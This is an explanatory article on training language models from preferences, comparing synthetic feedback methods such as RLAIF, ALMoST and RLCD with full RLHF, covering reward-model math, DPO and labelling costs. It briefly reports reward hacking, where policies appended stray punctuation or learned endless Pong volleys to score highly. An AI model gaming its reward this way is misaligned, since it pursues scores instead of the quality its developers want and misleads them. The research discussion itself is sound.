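# Training language models on human preferences with few human labels: synthetic feedback compared with full RLHF

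## How a model is trained on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns from many such marks to score answers, and the language model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that score well. Collecting these marks is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to generate them automatically with rules, get them from other language models, or train with fewer human marks. How closely these methods match full RLHF depends on particular parts of the training process.

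A *comparison* is a prompt with two candidate answers and a *preference label* marking which answer is better. A label is human if a person gave it and synthetic if a rule or a model did. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts according to the rewards it receives.

### Origins

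The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. The learning system got its reward only from a predictor, which was fitted to the human choices during training, and had no access to the task's true score. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 human labels, were more mixed.

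The same experiments already compared human labels with synthetic ones. In some runs a program replaced the person and always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On one task they did better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright. A program can't label language this way, because a summary or a reply has no true score to look up.

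Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method's use on language models to 2019, when a paper first applied reward models to text. Researchers extended it to summarization in 2020. In 2022, OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, established the three-stage recipe that later work treats as the standard. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight changes in data collection.

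### One prompt through the pipeline

A statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the answers of many models. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. One answer was just "Jacob Zuma", who had left office by then. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

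After its first training, on a large body of text, a model has learned only to continue documents, so it is poorly equipped to give either answer. Lambert shows one such model completing a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then continuing with unrelated fragments. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) addresses this by training the model to imitate example answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

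Good example answers are expensive to write, and Liu and colleagues point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. A comparison also provides information about what to avoid, which an example answer lacks.

The SFT model generates two answers to the question about South Africa. It samples each one at random from its own probabilities, so the two usually differ. In practice, the answers can also come from different models, as the two PRISM answers did. A person then marks the better answer. The label doesn't record how much better it is or why.

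Many thousands of such comparisons are used to train the *reward model*. This is usually a copy of a language model whose final layer produces a single number, the reward of an answer given its prompt. In the last stage, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person reads these answers during training, so the labellers' preferences reach the policy only through the reward model. *Full RLHF* is this whole sequence, with a reward model trained only on human comparisons.

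### From labels to rewards

The step from labels to numbers rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the reward $r_A$ and answer B the reward $r_B$, the probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Rewards work like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2, the difference is 1.0, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer is 0.73. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability, because only the difference between rewards for answers to the same prompt matters.

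Training adjusts the reward model until the labels that people actually gave become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing, on average over all comparisons, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

For the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the label is wrong and marks the Zuma answer as better, the difference changes sign, the probability of the recorded label falls to 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. Training reduces the loss, so it now pushes the Zuma answer's reward up and the other answer's reward down. The strength of the push is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the label, which is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the wrong one. As the gap between the rewards grows, the wrong label's push becomes stronger and the correct label's becomes weaker.

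| Reward of the better answer minus reward of the worse | Probability that the better answer wins | Loss if the label is right | Loss if the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Every label then has a probability of at least 0.05, so the loss on a single mistake cannot exceed about 3.0.

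The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose people would choose the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time, and a careless source flips one label in ten at random. The observed share drops to 68%, and the best-fitting reward gap shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.78. The order of the answers stays the same, and more labels will make it more certain. But if a source always marks the longer answer as better, the reward model will learn that length is good, and more labels from that source will reinforce the error.

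### The policy update and its penalty

It would be natural to train the policy for the highest possible reward and nothing else. The usual objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from which training started, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the policy differs from this starting model. It is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the policy's own answers, and is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

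The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, learned from a limited range of answers, often ones that the SFT model wrote. As the policy changes, its answers move outside that range and the scores become less reliable, but the training algorithm keeps making high-scoring answers more likely. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of human and synthetic labels, the trained policies often ended their summaries with stray full stops and spaces. The researchers suspected *reward hacking*, in which a policy learns to produce text that scores highly without being good, and removed the symbols before people judged the summaries. Christiano and colleagues had seen another case in the game of Pong. When the reward predictor was trained only on early clips, their system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played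 volleys that repeated endlessly. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changed solved the problem, but doing so keeps drawing on the *annotation budget*, the number of human labels a project can afford, or the money it has for them.

The objective has an exact solution, which makes the role of $\beta$ easy to see:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

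where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the two answers with rewards 1.2 and 0.2, and a starting model that finds them equally likely. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy favours the Ramaphosa answer by 2.7 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds are 7.4 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000 to 1. If the reward model had ranked the two the wrong way round, the same odds would favour the wrong answer. A weak penalty therefore makes sense only with a reward model that deserves the trust.

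*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses this solution to avoid training a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They solved the formula for the reward, which equals $\beta \log (\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted, so the difference can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$. Training then raises the policy's probability for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, each measured against the starting model. It uses a fixed set of comparisons and samples no new answers. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO is much simpler to implement and trains more steadily. Lambert reads the controlled studies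 as showing that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, partly because the answers it trains on often come from other models or earlier versions of the policy. He still thinks most practitioners should start with DPO-style training on synthetic comparisons. DPO needs comparisons just as full RLHF does, so errors in the labels carry over to the trained model.

*Best-of-N sampling* draws N answers from a model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It leaves the model unchanged, and researchers often use it as a baseline for RLHF.

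### Where people do the work

The pipeline relies on people to write the example answers for SFT, label the comparisons, and evaluate the finished policy. *Synthetic feedback* replaces the human comparison labels with preference labels or rewards produced without a person judging the answers in question. When these labels or rewards come from an *AI judge*, a language model prompted or trained to say which answer is better or to score an answer, the pipeline is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). Many recent recipes also use a model to write the example answers, which is a separate way to reduce human work.

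Lee and colleagues trained the reward models of their RLAIF policies on synthetic labels alone, but they still used human labels elsewhere in the process. For each task, they used between 3,000 and 4,000 human-labelled comparisons to measure how well various prompts for the judge worked and to pick the best one. For the final evaluation, they collected about 2,000 sets of answers, each rated by three people. A project starting from nothing would still have to obtain human labels for choosing prompts and for evaluation.

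### Three measures of success

Studies of synthetic feedback report three percentages that are easy to confuse. The *agreement rate* is the share of comparisons on which two sources of labels pick the same answer. It describes the labels, before any training. *Reward model accuracy* is the share of held-out human comparisons in which the reward model scores the human-preferred answer higher. The *win rate* is the share of prompts on which one policy's answer is preferred to another's. A win rate of 50% means a tie, and the rate depends on who judges.

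Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels for training models to summarize Reddit posts. Their AI judge agreed with the human labels on 78.0% of comparisons. That is high compared with the 73–77% agreement between human annotators that earlier work found on the full dataset, but the 78.0% comes only from comparisons on which the annotator was confident. The reward model trained on human labels was 79.3% accurate, against 74.2% for the one trained on the judge's labels. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the held-out comparisons came from the same pool as the human training labels. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with human labels to the SFT model 73% of the time, and preferred the RLAIF policy to the SFT model 71% of the time. That difference was not statistically significant, and evaluators split evenly when they compared the two policies directly.

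A smaller experiment in the same study showed that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. The researchers labelled the data twice, once with a bare prompt to the judge and once with detailed instructions and a request for reasoning. The detailed prompt raised the agreement rate from 76.1% to 78.0%, but the resulting reward model's accuracy was lower, at 74.2% compared with 77.9%. Human evaluators still preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. The better policy therefore came from the labels with the higher agreement rate, but two policies on one task cannot establish that agreement is generally a better guide than reward model accuracy. Lee and colleagues concluded that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people judge the answers.

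## What full RLHF needs and what it costs

The usual reference point for full RLHF is InstructGPT, for which OpenAI published a count of the human work involved. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. A screening test measured, among other things, how often candidates' rankings of answers matched the researchers' own. Those selected received training and detailed written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, ranked model answers to train the reward model, and judged the finished policies.

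### The InstructGPT inventory

The training data consisted of 12,725 prompts with example answers, 33,207 prompts with ranked answers, and 31,144 unlabeled prompts that the policy answered during reinforcement learning. Contractors also had to write prompts for the first InstructGPT models, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The count of example answers overstates how much the contractors wrote, though, because the researchers turned some of their instructions into several training examples each by attaching different sets of worked examples.

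The 33,207 figure is the number of prompts, not comparisons. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36, and the total is between about 199,000 and 1.2 million. Ouyang and colleagues say only that the total is an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts. A project that collected 33,000 single comparisons would have at most a sixth as many.

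However, pairs from a ranking can carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons. There are 24 ways to order four answers, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits of information, while six unrelated comparisons could carry 6. For nine answers, the limits are 18.5 bits for a ranking and 36 for separate comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each answer appeared several times, and the reward model overfitted (fitted its training data too closely to do well on new data) within a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Ranking still requires less reading, since the contractor reads nine answers instead of the 72 in 36 separate comparisons.

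Contractors ranked answers to another 17,887 prompts, which the researchers set aside to check the reward model. These rankings make up more than a third of the total and are not included in the training figure.

Full RLHF took far less computation than pretraining the underlying model. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations a second) and SFT took 4.9, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Labellers preferred the finished model's answers to those of the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time, a margin that a cheaper source of labels would have to match.

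### Other collections

Two years earlier, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had released 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Lee and colleagues, who used this dataset for their summarization experiments, put the number at 92,000. The labelling took thousands of hours and a great deal of the researchers' own time. As a result, the team could not collect an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries to test whether comparisons were the better use of the money.

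Anthropic's basic sets are of similar size. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic's own paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reports another 22,000 helpfulness comparisons that include answers from models already trained with RLHF.

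*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers gather and use preference data, reports that Anthropic discarded ties and every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference. Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons it did not have to label, built from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, where users' votes served as labels.

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes over a million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. As the models improved, annotators found it harder to choose between their answers. The share of pairs they rated as nearly equal rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell. If Meta had used Anthropic's filter, it would have discarded a growing share of the labels it paid for.

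| Collection | Human judgements for the reward model | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons (92,000 as Lee and colleagues count them) | Successive policies, baseline models and the Reddit users' own summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,207 rankings, or roughly 0.2 to 1.2 million pairs | Mostly SFT models, some later policies |
| Anthropic | About 86,000 comparisons, plus 22,000 | A fixed set, then updated RLHF models |
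| *Llama 2* | Over 1 million comparisons | Successive versions of the chat model |

### The price of a label

Lee and colleagues worked out what a label costs on the summarization task, at 2023 prices. Google Cloud's annotation service charged between $90 and $129 for 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 a unit. A Reddit post with two summaries averages 304 words, so a human label costs

$$\frac{304}{50} \times \$0.11 \approx \$0.67$$

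For the AI judge they used the price of GPT-4, although the judge in their experiments was Google's PaLM 2. The prompt takes 830 tokens, at $0.03 per thousand, and the judge's written reasoning takes 61, at $0.06 per thousand. Each comparison needs two calls, with the summaries in opposite orders, because the order can sway the judge:

$$2 \times (0.830 \times \$0.03 + 0.061 \times \$0.06) \approx \$0.06$$

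At those rates, 92,000 comparisons would cost about $61,600 with human labels and $5,500 with synthetic ones. Across Google's price range, the human labels would cost between $50,000 and $72,000. Human labels for a million comparisons, the size of Meta's collection, would cost $670,000 at the same $0.67 per label, and more if the texts were longer.

Stiennon and colleagues report "thousands" of hours of labour, which allows a rough check of the $0.67 estimate. At that price, their 64,832 labels would cost about $43,400. That would pay about $22 an hour if the work took 2,000 hours, or under $9 if it took 5,000, before any labelling company took its share. The estimate looks reasonable for quick work but perhaps too low for work as closely supervised as theirs.

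Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimate leaves out annotator training, the higher pay of experts and the cost of setting up the AI judge. It also omits quality control. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, workers also answered test questions that were not used in the experiments, and the researchers discarded the data of workers who did badly. They note that the number of labels they report somewhat understates the true human cost. Most of these items raise the cost of human labels. Expertise probably matters most, because a doctor charges far more than a crowdworker to compare two answers, while an AI judge's price per token stays the same.

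Other omissions narrow the cost gap between human and synthetic labels. Lee and colleagues chose the judge's prompt using human labels from existing datasets, which a new project would have to buy. The 3,000 to 4,000 labels for one task would cost $2,000 to $2,700, reducing the cost advantage of synthetic labels from elevenfold to about eightfold. The judge also wrote only short reasoning. At the same prices, a judge that wrote 1,000 tokens per call would cost $0.17 per comparison, a quarter of the human price. Both the human and the GPT-4 prices date from 2023, and there is no reason to expect the ratio between them to have stayed the same.

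Cheaper labels don't lower the other costs of RLHF. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summarization model of Stiennon and colleagues with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, and changing the source of the labels would not reduce that.

### How far people agree

Human labels are an imperfect standard, because people often disagree. In the summarization work, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, hired from the same sources without the screening test, agreed on 77.3%.

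These figures limit how accurate any reward model or judge can appear, but the limit can be higher than the agreement rate. If a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular of two answers, two people chosen at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A perfect predictor, which always picks the more popular answer, matches a random person with probability $p$.

If every comparison is equally contested, 73% agreement means that $p$ is 0.84, so the perfect predictor scores 84%. But people might instead be unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. They would still agree 73% of the time, and now the perfect predictor would score only 73%. Every other mixture falls between these cases. For an agreement rate $A$ between randomly chosen people from one population,

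$$A \;\le\; \text{highest possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If human annotators agree with each other 77% of the time, the highest accuracy any judge can reach in predicting their labels is between 77% and 87%. A reward model can therefore score above the human agreement rate without any flaw in the test, as the one Lee and colleagues trained on human labels did, at 79.3%. An AI judge that agrees with people 78% of the time may be close to the limit or several points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

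Who the labellers are also matters. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the labels from the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of those from the fifth group.

Random disagreement averages out over many comparisons, and a project can also pay several people to label each one. If each person picks the more popular answer 84% of the time, the majority of three people picks it 93% of the time, at three times the price. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, citing the cost.

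Systematic disagreement is more serious. In the 2019 OpenAI study, an author and a labeller chose the same Reddit summary only 38% of the time, but they were choosing among several candidates, so this figure can't be compared with agreement rates for pairs. Stiennon and colleagues report that these labellers liked summaries copied from the original text, and that the trained model mostly copied. In their own project, they reached 77% agreement by giving labellers regular feedback and monitoring them throughout, which took much of the researchers' time.

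### What more labels buy

The most direct evidence on human labels comes from the same summarization project, in which Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, while each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Going from 8,000 labels to 64,000 takes three doublings, so it raised accuracy by a little over 3%. At $0.67 a label, this increases the cost from about $5,400 to $43,000, and the last doubling accounts for half of that total. Accuracy was still rising at 64,000 labels, but a team with a fixed annotation budget might do better to train a larger reward model on the labels it already has.

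Those figures describe the reward model, while *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) measured the policy itself. The Google DeepMind team trained a nine-billion-parameter model on up to 200,000 labels and tracked its win rate against the SFT model it started from. With ordinary RLHF, the win rate rose with the number of labels. However, a much larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the human choices used as labels and was also used to calculate the win rate.

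To project the results further, the team fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate, $n$ the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the results. Under this formula, every doubling of the labels removes the same fraction of the remaining losses. The win rate approaches 100% and never levels off below it, so the formula cannot reveal a point at which more labels stop helping.

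Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Does RLHF Scale?* that RLHF gains much less from extra data and computation than pretraining does. Asghari and colleagues cite this as evidence that large increases in preference data bring little, but the experiments don't quite support that reading. When Hou and colleagues gave the policy more than 200,000 prompts, its results on mathematics and programming improved quickly and then levelled off almost completely, even though the reward kept climbing. Those prompts carried no preference labels, and the experiment varied how long the policy trained against a finished reward model.

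Training the reward model on more data helped. The experiment used 11,000 mathematics questions, with between 5 and 40 solutions to each. For a given amount of data, adding new questions worked better than adding solutions to the same questions, and the improvement from new questions was close to linear. However, the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, which people agree on far more readily than which summary is better.

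On a test of general conversation, Hou and colleagues found that a policy trained with a reward model of 9 billion parameters did better than one trained with 32 billion. They suggest that the larger model fitted the noise in the preference labels. If so, the advice to use a larger reward model would hold only where labels are fairly consistent, as they were for the summaries.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also examines prompts. Raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy worse, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of good prompts. These findings don't establish how many human preference labels a general assistant needs, but they do suggest that a small labeling budget is more effective when the labels cover many different prompts.

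### Which full RLHF?

A benchmark should specify when labels are collected as well as how many. Asghari and colleagues compared procedures that all count as full RLHF in the sense used here, except that their labellers were simulated.

In *single-batch* collection, the starting model writes all the answers, and a single round of labelling and training follows, so nobody labels the improved model's answers.

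*Periodic* collection repeats this cycle. After each round, the latest policy writes the next set of answers, and the developers train a new reward model and a new policy on all the labels so far. Asghari and colleagues used rounds of 25,600 labels, so 200,000 labels would take about eight rounds. Smaller rounds keep the labels closer to the current policy, but the developers must retrain both models more often.

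*Continuous* collection updates both models as labels arrive, in this experiment after every 64. When combined with a method for choosing which answers to compare, it matched single-batch training on 200,000 simulated labels with fewer than 20,000. At the summarization price, 20,000 human labels would cost $13,400, about as much as the $12,000 for 200,000 synthetic ones. If the result held with real people, collecting labels this way could cancel most of the price advantage of an AI judge.

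Continuous collection has drawbacks with real people. The 2019 OpenAI study collected labels during training, and Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches as one of two steps to improve label quality. They called this "offline", the word Asghari and colleagues use for single-batch collection. But Stiennon and colleagues' procedure was periodic, because they alternated between collecting labels and retraining on everything gathered so far. Meta's weekly batches were also periodic. InstructGPT's collection was mostly single-batch, since most of its comparisons involved answers from SFT models.

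Lee and colleagues found that evaluators had no preference between summarization policies trained with human labels and with AI labels. Both reward models learned from the same fixed set of about 92,000 pairs of summaries, which isolated the effect of the label source. But the summaries came from OpenAI's models and Reddit users, never from the Google model being trained, so the synthetic labels matched only single-batch RLHF. A policy trained with the same number of human labels, collected periodically or continuously on its own answers, would probably have been harder to match.

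## Comparisons built by rule, without a judge

A developer who decides how a model writes two answers can often guess which will be better before anyone reads them. A 30-billion-parameter model usually writes better answers than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and a model asked for a helpful answer usually writes a better one than the same model asked for an unhelpful answer. Several methods use these guesses as preference labels, so no person or AI judge has to compare the answers. The main requirement is computing time to generate them. Some labels will be wrong, and the results depend on how often this happens and whether the errors follow a pattern.

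### How ALMoST made its comparisons

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, trained an assistant called ALMoST using comparisons built by rule. They started from LLaMA, a family of Meta models with no instruction or preference training. Anthropic researchers had observed in 2021 that people tend to prefer answers from larger models and from models with longer prompts. Kim and colleagues took this as their rule and added that answers from models with better-written prompts should also be preferred.

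Kim and colleagues wrote ten questions by hand, and the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA used them as examples to generate about 10,000 more. Five versions of LLaMA then answered each question. Each version's prompt began with a few sample conversations showing how an assistant behaves. Four versions used conversations written at Anthropic. The version that the rule ranked highest used three that they had revised to make the replies longer and more thorough.

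| Presumed rank | Model size | Sample conversations | Wins against Alpaca in 160 GPT-4 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 billion | 3 revised | 77 |
| 2 | 30 billion | 5 from Anthropic | 39 |
| 3 | 13 billion | 3 from Anthropic | 17 |
| 4 | 7 billion | 3 from Anthropic | 12 |
| 5 | 7 billion | 1 from Anthropic | 12 |

The last column shows a separate check in which GPT-4 compared each version with Alpaca, another assistant, on 80 questions, with the answers shown in both orders. The results broadly match the presumed ranking, but the bottom two versions did equally well, so labels that favour three sample conversations over one probably contain little information. The quality of the samples mattered most. With the revised conversations, the 7-billion-parameter model won 52 times, more than the 30-billion-parameter model did with Anthropic's conversations.

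Five ranked answers contain ten pairs, so 10,000 questions could produce 100,000 comparisons. Kim and colleagues kept only 13,687, after two rounds of filtering.

A keyword and length filter discarded answers with phrases such as "I don't know". It also required the presumed winner to be longer than the other answer, or at least longer than $M - S/2$, where $M$ is the mean length of the answers and $S$ their standard deviation. For example, one prompt was a question about what the assistant could say about the moon. The 13-billion-parameter model's reply was only a question about what the user would like to know, while the 7-billion-parameter model's reply gave several facts. The rule favoured the larger model's reply, but the filter removed the pair.

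For the other filter, the researchers trained a reward model on 20,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept a synthetic comparison only if this model also gave the higher score to the answer presumed better.

The researchers trained ALMoST's own reward model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on the remaining comparisons. They then sampled four answers per prompt from the highest-ranked version of LLaMA and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This produced about 20,000 example answers, which they used to fine-tune another 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Finally, they trained that model with reinforcement learning against the reward model, with the usual KL penalty.

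According to GPT-4, an SFT model trained on the best of four answers, as selected by the reward model, beat Alpaca 54.3% of the time, compared with 40.0% for one trained without selection. Replacing the handful of conversations that the researchers had revised by hand with Anthropic's, again without selection, lowered the figure from 40.0% to 15.0%. The revised conversations therefore contributed more than the reward model did at this stage.

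### What "90% performance" means

Kim and colleagues tested the reward model on human comparisons from Anthropic's basic helpfulness set and compared it with models trained on that set's human labels.

| Source of the preference | Training comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | None | 50.0% |
| Rule, without the keyword and length filter | Not reported | 55.5% |
| Always the longer answer | None | 59.4% |
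| Rule, without the StackExchange filter | Not reported | 63.3% |
| StackExchange pairs only | 25,057 | 63.7% |
| Rule with both filters | 13,687 | 65.2% |
| Human labels, single-turn conversations only | 11,738 | 65.2% |
| Human labels, whole training set | 43,835 | 71.8% |

The paper describes the synthetic comparisons as achieving 90% of the performance of the full human set. This is 65.2 divided by 71.8, which gives the method credit for the 50% that a coin toss would get. A fairer calculation subtracts a baseline $b$ from both figures:

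$$\frac{65.2 - b}{71.8 - b}$$

The synthetic comparisons achieve 70% of the improvement over chance that the human labels do, and 47% of the improvement over the length baseline. The second figure is probably more useful, since choosing the longer answer requires no training. The share falls to 19% when the baseline is the reward model trained on StackExchange alone.

However, part of the gap may come from the format, because the full human set includes conversations with several turns and the synthetic set has only single questions. On single-turn data, the synthetic comparisons did as well as 11,738 human ones, which would cost about $7,900 at the summarization price of $0.67 each. Using synthetic comparisons therefore saves money, but this result doesn't show that adding more of them would close the remaining gap.

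The keyword and length filter accounts for much of the result. Without it, the reward model was less accurate than a baseline that chooses the longer answer. Kim and colleagues argue that the filter avoids a bias towards length, because the reward model trained with it beats this baseline. But beating the baseline shows only that the model learned something besides length, and it could still overvalue long answers.

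The paper also counts only 18 human annotations, the ten questions and eight sample conversations, and leaves out the StackExchange data, which rests on users' votes. Nobody had to pay for those votes, but they are still human judgements, and many languages and subjects have no comparable site. Without the StackExchange data, the method's accuracy was 63.3%, still 3.9 points above the length baseline.

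### The finished assistant

Three workers judged ALMoST against each of three other 7-billion-parameter assistants on 80 questions. ALMoST won 55.0% of the time against Alpaca and 58.8% against Dolly-v2, with ties counted separately. Against Vicuna it won 25%, tied 25% and lost 50%.

None of these opponents had gone through full RLHF. Alpaca is a LLaMA model trained to imitate answers from InstructGPT, and Vicuna is a LLaMA model trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Dolly-v2 was trained on 15,000 human-written examples but started from a different base model, Pythia. To compare synthetic with human labels, the researchers would have had to train the same LLaMA model on human comparisons and ask people to judge the two policies. They did not do this, so the human evaluation is better evidence about ALMoST as a whole than about its labels.

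The contribution of reinforcement learning is also uncertain. On 80 questions, ALMoST beat its own SFT model 30 times (37.5%), tied 29 times (36.3%) and lost 21 times, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from 31.3% for the original LLaMA to 28.9%. Alpaca scored 40.3%.

### Contrasting prompts

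ALMoST compares models of different sizes with different prompts, whereas reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD) uses one model and changes a few words of its prompt. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had LLaMA answer each question twice, once with a short note asking for a harmless response and once with a note asking for a harmful one. They always labeled the answer to the harmless prompt as preferred. For helpfulness, the notes asked for helpful and unhelpful responses. They kept the two prompts otherwise as similar as possible so that the answers would not differ in irrelevant ways.

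RLCD is designed to avoid comparisons between answers that are too similar to judge reliably. In one conversation, a user wanted help making a damaging claim about someone. Without contrasting prompts, LLaMA produced two answers that both went along with the request, yet the AI judge gave one of them a 58% chance of being better. Contrasting prompts instead produced one answer that warned against the idea and one that encouraged it. This approach yields fewer wrong labels, but it leaves out the close cases, where an accurate label might teach the model the most.

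Building comparisons by rule led to more helpful answers than using a judge when the model supplying the comparisons was small. Human raters compared 200 pairs of answers on a scale where 4.5 means a tie. When the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA supplied the training comparisons, RLCD scored 5.88 for helpfulness against 3.12 for RLAIF, which used the same LLaMA as its judge. When the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA supplied them, RLCD scored 4.51 and RLAIF 4.49.

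Yang and colleagues also tested the labelling separately, by keeping the contrasting answers but asking LLaMA to relabel them as a judge. When the smaller model did the relabelling, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels 86% of the time on both harmlessness and helpfulness. With the larger model, this fell to 55% on harmlessness, 47% on helpfulness and 36% on story outlines. The small LLaMA could write a good and a bad answer on request but could not reliably tell them apart afterwards. Current judges are far more capable than either LLaMA model, so labels built into the prompt may no longer be much more accurate, although they remain cheaper.

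The method's reward models were also tested on 2,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. On helpfulness, the model trained on the smaller LLaMA's data was 64.4% accurate and the one trained on the larger LLaMA's data was 66.7% accurate, close to ALMoST's 65.2%. On harmlessness, they reached only 52.4% and 55.9%. Human raters still found the trained policies less harmful than the original LLaMA. But the experiments include no policy trained on human comparisons, so they don't show how much the weak harmlessness labels worsened the policies.

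*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that prompting a model for a good answer doesn't guarantee one, because of the model's limited grasp of instructions and the randomness of its output. It proposes having the same model score the two answers, which brings back a form of AI judge.

### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

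The most widely used method derived from these again uses model size to build comparisons. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that the quality gap between two answers, which they call the *delta*, can improve a policy even if neither answer is better than what the policy already produces.

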